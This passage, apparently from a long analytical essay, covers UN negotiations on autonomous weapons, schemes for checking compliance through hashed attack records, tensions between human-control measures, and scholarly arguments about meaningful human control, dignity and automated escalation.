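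States agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the expert group will make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a Swiss broadcaster's report, uses "develop" instead of "elaborate", probably a different translation of the same French word. Thöni said that delegations chose this verb because some of them would not accept "negotiate".

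The group's previous mandate, which the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva has published, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group now has to write the instrument itself, but states have not agreed in advance to ban any category of weapon, and a state that dislikes the result can still refuse its consent in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

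Most states wanted to go further and start negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour in September, 70 of them members of the convention, and Al Bayan cites a Reuters figure of about 100 in November. They mainly argue that the matter is urgent. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that armies were already deploying these weapons and would find them harder to give up once they relied on them. Austria wanted legal clarity instead of many national interpretations. Panama's delegate argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when an operation leads to a violation. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office was also worried that armed groups and criminals could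 get weapons that target people if states do not prohibit them.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, arguing that the existing law of war is enough. Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Israel had resisted wording that might bring in obligations from outside the law of war. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of AI weapons, also want more freedom to build them.

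Existing law covers these weapons and forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how large an area a commander may let a weapon search. States also disagree about whether an accidental attack by a malfunctioning weapon violates the law. A protocol could settle both points. If Russia's claim about reduced harm is right, it is a reason to allow accurate weapons, but those weapons could still operate within limits on area and time.

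The supporters also face a difficulty, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Al Bayan notes that some observers want negotiations outside the convention if the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours announced that they were leaving it. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes a more modest approach, whose advocates think declarations and guidance can influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. One example is the Political Declaration, which benefits from having been proposed by the United States but is weak because a state that ignores it loses only reputation.

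### Checking compliance

Even states that accept a binding rule will want to know whether their rivals obey it. An inspector would face the same problem as the investigators in Ukraine, who cannot tell from hardware alone whether a drone selects its own targets. The army can also install different software after the inspector leaves. The chair's description of the weapons makes inspection harder because it is based on what a system can do, and one software update may give an ordinary guided drone the capability described.

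Nobody can abort a drone's attack if the drone cannot receive signals. An inspector could examine the hardware to check a rule that every munition must carry a working communications link, but could not tell from the hardware whether anyone used the link.

An inspector would learn more from reading the software, but states are unlikely to allow it. Türkiye put on record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require sharing source code or training data. Even with the code, an inspector would have to confirm that the munitions in the field run the same version, and for a neural network she would also need to test what it attacks. The December draft provides only for internal investigations by each state and a voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews, with no outside inspection. A protocol without inspections would still have some value, since the convention's ban on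 blinding lasers has no inspection system either.

Some proposals would check records of attacks instead of weapons. In a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep tamper-proof evidence of the human decision behind each use of force. In outline, such a scheme could work like this:

1. For every attack, the control station records the order, the picture that the operator saw, her decision and the time.
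2. A program computes a hash from the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The army keeps the record secret and sends only the hash to an international body.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the army shows the record to inspectors. They compute the hash again and compare it with the one on file.

The army files a hash of each record, which reveals nothing during the war and prevents the army from rewriting the record afterwards. But the army can still falsify a record before computing the hash, or leave an attack out. If outside investigators find the remains of 500 munitions and the army has filed only 480 hashes, at least 20 attacks need explaining, but in a long war nobody will have a complete count of the wreckage. Even a genuine record proves only that an operator pressed "approve", not that she looked at the picture. For a munition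 out of contact, the record can contain only the launch order and the limits.

Outsiders can check whether a weapon stayed within limits on its use more easily than whether a commander exercised "appropriate" judgement. Satellite images, wreckage and witnesses can often establish what a munition hit, and roughly where and when. Suppose an army files a hash of the permitted area and time before each launch, and a munition then destroys a barn 15 kilometres outside that area, two hours after it should have shut down. Disclosing the original record would prove the violation, and other states could draw their own conclusions if the army refused. Violations of rules against operating in towns or attacking people would leave similar evidence.

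A difficulty remains because a piloted drone could have hit the same barn. An army accused of breaking the limits could claim that a person chose the target, and the wreckage might not disprove this. States could address the problem by applying the limits to all loitering munitions and exempting only attacks for which the army can produce a record of human approval. The army, which has the evidence, would then bear the burden of proof. Armies that rely on piloted munitions in towns would have to log every attack, and the states that refused to accept the word "negotiate" would probably resist that too.

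## Whether four solutions add up to control

The UN experts' draft presents its measures as a list, which implies that people can design measures for each of the four problems separately and that an army that adopts them all has its weapon under control. Some of the measures do help one another, but others interfere with each other, and several scholars doubt that control can be divided into parts that an army can adopt separately.

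### Measures that conflict

Explaining a target takes time that the operator may need for her veto. Suppose she has 60 seconds to call off a munition after it proposes a target. She needs 15 seconds to look at the camera picture and 5 to send the abort command. Engineers then add a display that explains the network's score, which takes 30 seconds to read. In separate tests, crews understand the display and send the abort command in time, so both measures pass. They also work together for one munition, because she needs only 50 of her 60 seconds. But if two munitions propose targets at the same moment, she needs:

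2 × (15 + 30 + 5) = 100 seconds

She can skip the explanations, which cuts the total to 40 seconds, or she can study one target properly and let the other attack go ahead unexamined. The army could give her longer by making the munitions circle, but the enemy would then have longer to shoot them down, and civilians could arrive. A ship's gun cannot delay firing at all. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz cites Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that if a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late when to turn it off.

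Requiring approval for every attack conflicts with predictability, because approval needs a radio link and the enemy can jam it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 targets a munition proposes are mistakes, and its operator rejects 18 of those 20. Testers who try the munition and operator together will correctly forecast 2 wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals. If the army has set the munition to attack without approval when the link fails, jamming raises that figure to 20. The enemy also chooses when to jam the link, and could wait until the munition is over a town.

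The army can keep the forecast valid by making the munition turn back when it loses the link, but then a jammer can stop every attack. Some missions also depend on radio silence. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, imagines an autonomous stealth aircraft that enters enemy territory and destroys its target without contacting anyone. An army that wants such an aircraft will not want to approve its attacks by radio. At the least, testers should make one forecast with the operator and another without her, and commanders should use the worse forecast wherever they expect jamming.

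### Measures that support each other

An operator's understanding can help or hinder a veto, depending largely on when she acquires it. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, points out that some users whose main concern is safety need only know the common ways a system fails, so they can tell when not to trust it. An operator can learn these in training. If she knows that her munition mistakes bulldozers for tanks, she can look for a gun barrel, which might take five seconds. Learning this beforehand saves time during the attack that she would otherwise spend reading a long explanation on her screen.

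Operating limits can likewise make responsibility clearer. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers probably are not. These limits make the weapon easier to predict and leave a record of the risk the commander accepted. If she sends the weapon to a busy building site at noon and it kills a bulldozer driver, her mistake is clear without examining the software.

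### The moral crumple zone

An army can make matters worse by solving only the problem of responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which she had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

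Her main cases are civilian. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through his own stick what the other was doing, which made their job harder. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The official report gave several causes, and Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots.

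Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Yet within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over.

Elish writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so she does not claim that such operators are blameless. She objects that control had spread to designers, managers and regulators while responsibility stayed with the pilot. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then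 investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Armies could learn from this to investigate before they name a culprit.

Suppose an army puts one officer in charge of 30 munitions and orders that she answer for every target she fails to reject. All 30 propose a target within the same minute, which gives her two seconds for each, and one of them destroys a bus. The army has formally solved the responsibility problem, because its order names her, but it has punished someone who could hardly have prevented the deaths. Blaming her also gives the army less reason to look for the fault in the software or to hire more operators, so her successor faces the same impossible job.

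The army should therefore hold an officer responsible for a decision only if tests show that trained people in her position can make it. If they catch hardly any planted errors when given two seconds per target, whoever set that pace should answer for the bus.

### Objections to dividing control

All four problems assume that a person's judgement stays the same while engineers give her more time, better information or a clearer duty. Schwarz objects that working with AI weapons changes how people judge, so the weapons are not neutral tools. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let vehicle crews find and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. Its software lists "objects of interest" for the operator to choose from. An officer who has worked this way for two years may become quick at choosing between the objects and stop asking whether any of them needs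 attacking. Schwarz fears that people's moral skills will waste away as a result. She concedes that training might help, but frequent software updates can keep an operator from forming a reliable picture of how the system works.

Schwarz argues mainly from theory and from research on how people use computers. The experiments with Israeli personnel and West Point cadets cannot settle whether she is right, because they were brief and her claim is about effects over years. Her argument shows that an army cannot test a crew once and assume that they will judge as well after two years with the machine, though it doesn't show that dividing control is a mistake. The army could retest crews regularly and have them study some scenes without the software's suggestions, to see whether they still notice what the machine leaves out.

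Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, also warn that the standard of control may fall while diplomats are still debating it. They distinguish deliberate attempts to make a norm, such as the UN talks, from unspoken norms that grow out of building, testing and using weapons. Armies have used air-defence systems with automated targeting for decades. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. If one supervisor had a minute to check 36 engagements, she would have less than two seconds for each. Yet hardly anyone calls this an unacceptable loss of control, and armies kept the Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft. Bode and Huelss add that states kept such weapons out of the UN talks by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems".

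Bode and Huelss's evidence shows that armies tolerate weak control in air defence. It is weaker evidence of a general norm, since people may accept these systems only because they fire mostly at missiles and aircraft. Bode and Huelss also report that a Pentagon advisory panel criticised the Patriot for having been given too much autonomy. But their worry applies directly to Horowitz and Scharre, who want any definition of meaningful control to fit existing practice, because such a definition would weaken if practice got worse. States could guard against this by writing fixed requirements into the rules, such as a minimum number of seconds per target.

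Davidovic objects that people who call for human control rarely say what it is for. She identifies five purposes, and each puts the human in a different place.

- For safety, the human belongs wherever tests show that she reduces mistakes.
- For responsibility, an institution has more freedom, and might even assign control arbitrarily as long as the assignment is clear.
- For dignity, on most accounts, a human must be the last link before a killing.
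- For democratic engagement and consent, the people whom the system affects must understand it well enough to accept or challenge its decisions.
- For the stability of an institution, the mere appearance of control may be enough to maintain public trust.

These purposes can conflict. If a missile-defence system makes fewer mistakes without a supervisor, safety is a reason to remove her, even though dignity may be a reason to keep her. Assigning responsibility also carries a risk, because an army that does so clearly but arbitrarily creates a moral crumple zone. Davidovic partly guards against this by saying that the responsible person probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the system.

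In *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023), Scott Robbins examines each word of the phrase. He asks which humans count, what they control, and whether designers, operators, governments and the people subject to a system each have the control they need. For a munition, a designer may control the training pictures, a commander the search area and an operator the final attack. If we say only that "humans" control the munition, we can miss the possibility that none of them controls the part that went wrong.

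Both arguments show that solving all four problems would amount to control only for a stated purpose and for particular people. If the purpose is to ensure that attacks are lawful and that someone can answer for them, the four problems cover most of what matters. They do not cover consent, because the people under the flight path have no say in how any of them is solved, and only authority bears much on dignity.

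### Can a weapon that nobody can reach be under control?

Wood's paper answers yes, which would make the most difficult part of the authority problem much less important. His argument runs as follows.

1. A machine has no will and makes no decisions. It carries out a process that people have started.
2. A weapon is under meaningful control if it extends its user's will, which requires her to know it well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do and to narrow the possible results.
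3. She can narrow them before launch by choosing the place, the time, the sensors and the kinds of target.
4. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful control even if nobody can supervise or stop it after launch.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a weapon that can do this. Wood thinks she has chosen to have each of the vehicles it attacks attacked. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He holds that control requires humans only in the policy loop. He argues that demanding human control over each attack would amount to an undeclared ban on autonomous weapons. It would also forbid existing missile defences that many people find unobjectionable.

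Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 Geneva briefing, takes a similar position in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. She writes that meaningful human control always meant processes and rules, never physical control, since nobody physically controls an arrow once it has left the bow. She thinks the underlying dispute is over how much authority a commander may delegate. She adds that people who prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate autonomous weapon, just because a human pressed the button, may be choosing the option that kills more civilians.

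Wood contrasts weapons that extend a user's will with systems to which people hand over their will. His main example of the second kind is decision-support software. An officer who approves whatever it recommends is formally in the loop but has stopped judging for herself. The commander who planned the attack on the map square, by contrast, had to consider the targets, the bystanders and the limits. Wood agrees with Schwarz that a human beside the machine may control very little, but they disagree about whether a commander can judge well enough in advance.

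Wood sometimes sets the standard for control very low, which weakens his argument. He says a person who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control of the rifle and is merely exercising it negligently. If so, saying that a weapon is under control reveals little about whether anyone should use it. His second step is more demanding because the user must be able to foresee the results, which requires good tests and real knowledge of the weapon. A commander using a new neural network in a town would often fail to meet this standard. Wood himself rules out weapons that learn during a mission.

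A harder problem is that the weapon extends the will its user had at launch. If the crew of one tank are surrendering beside it forty minutes later, she no longer wants it destroyed, but the weapon will still attack it. Wood would reply that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that longer delays call for more precautions. Precautions can make such a case less likely, but the user can act on a change of mind only if she can still reach the weapon.

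### If all four problems were solved

The supervisor of a munition that finds and attacks enemy soldiers might have a working veto and time to use it, and might know the munition's weaknesses. The tests might be sound, and a commander might answer for the results. Even then, some people would object that the machine picks out the person who dies, and that this violates human dignity.

Leveringhaus replies that a human makes the large choice, to attack enemy soldiers in a certain area, and the machine makes only the small one, which soldier to hit. In war, which soldier gets hit is often a matter of chance. When a gunner fires a mortar at an enemy position, it kills whoever happens to be standing in the wrong place, and nobody may ever know why it was him. If that doesn't violate the soldier's dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why the machine's choice should. Critics might answer that the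 gunner at least understands what a life is worth. In response, Leveringhaus points to the NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war, never saw their targets, and probably weren't thinking mainly about the value of human life.

The comparison shows that autonomous weapons are not the only ones that kill impersonally. A critic could accept this and conclude that mortars and high-altitude bombing are undignified too. Unlike a mortar shell, the munition has software that classifies a person as a target, but it is hard to see why that is a greater insult than being killed by a shell fired by someone who never knew the victim was there. The dignity objection is mainly to what does the killing, so better control over the munition would not answer it. Having a person choose each victim might, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous. The objection supports the Red Cross's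 proposal to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, but has little bearing on a munition that attacks an uncrewed radar.

Leveringhaus's own argument concerns human agency. Soldiers can refuse an order to kill, and historically they often have. A weapon that no one can reach will attack once it has selected someone, so nobody can revise the decision. He grants the objection that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, but thinks mercy can be morally desirable even when nobody is owed it. He also considers the objection that modern bombing already leaves little room for mercy, and answers that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to press the button.

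The strongest reply is that autonomous weapons might save lives. If they halved civilian deaths, it would be hard to reject them to preserve an occasional act of mercy towards a soldier. Leveringhaus accepts that such a gain could outweigh the loss of human agency, and claims only that the gain would have to be large. Unlike the dignity objection, Leveringhaus's objection is about control, specifically authority. A supervisor with a real veto could still show mercy, so the objection applies mainly to weapons that operate out of contact.

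Opposing autonomous weapons could also escalate a fight faster than people can follow. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can tell whether such weapons would cause more wars, but a small clash could grow quickly even if neither side wanted a war. Schwarz mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-speed trading programs took 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Investigators needed years to find the cause. Armed systems that react to each other could escalate in a similar way, though markets are only an analogy.

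In an invented case, one army's munition destroys an enemy launcher by mistake. The enemy's system automatically fires two munitions back, the first army's system replies with four, and each reply is twice as large as the last. If a reply takes 30 seconds, the tenth comes after five minutes and consists of:

2¹⁰ = 1,024 munitions

If an officer needs three minutes to find out what happened, the latest salvo will already have contained 64. Both systems have done what their testers predicted, but neither army could test its system against the other's software. Human doubt can interrupt such a sequence. Bode and Huelss recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly disbelieved a warning system's report of a nuclear attack in 1983. A system programmed to retaliate at once would have launched a strike in response to the false report.

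This objection concerns control over a whole exchange of fire rather than a single attack. It does not apply to every autonomous weapon, since a ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy nothing new to retaliate for. For weapons that strike back at launchers, armies could limit how many munitions a system may fire before a person has to approve more. With a limit of four on each side, the invented exchange would stop after eight munitions. An army that adopted such a limit alone might lose its launchers while its officers were still deciding, so the limit is much more likely to last if both sides adopt it.
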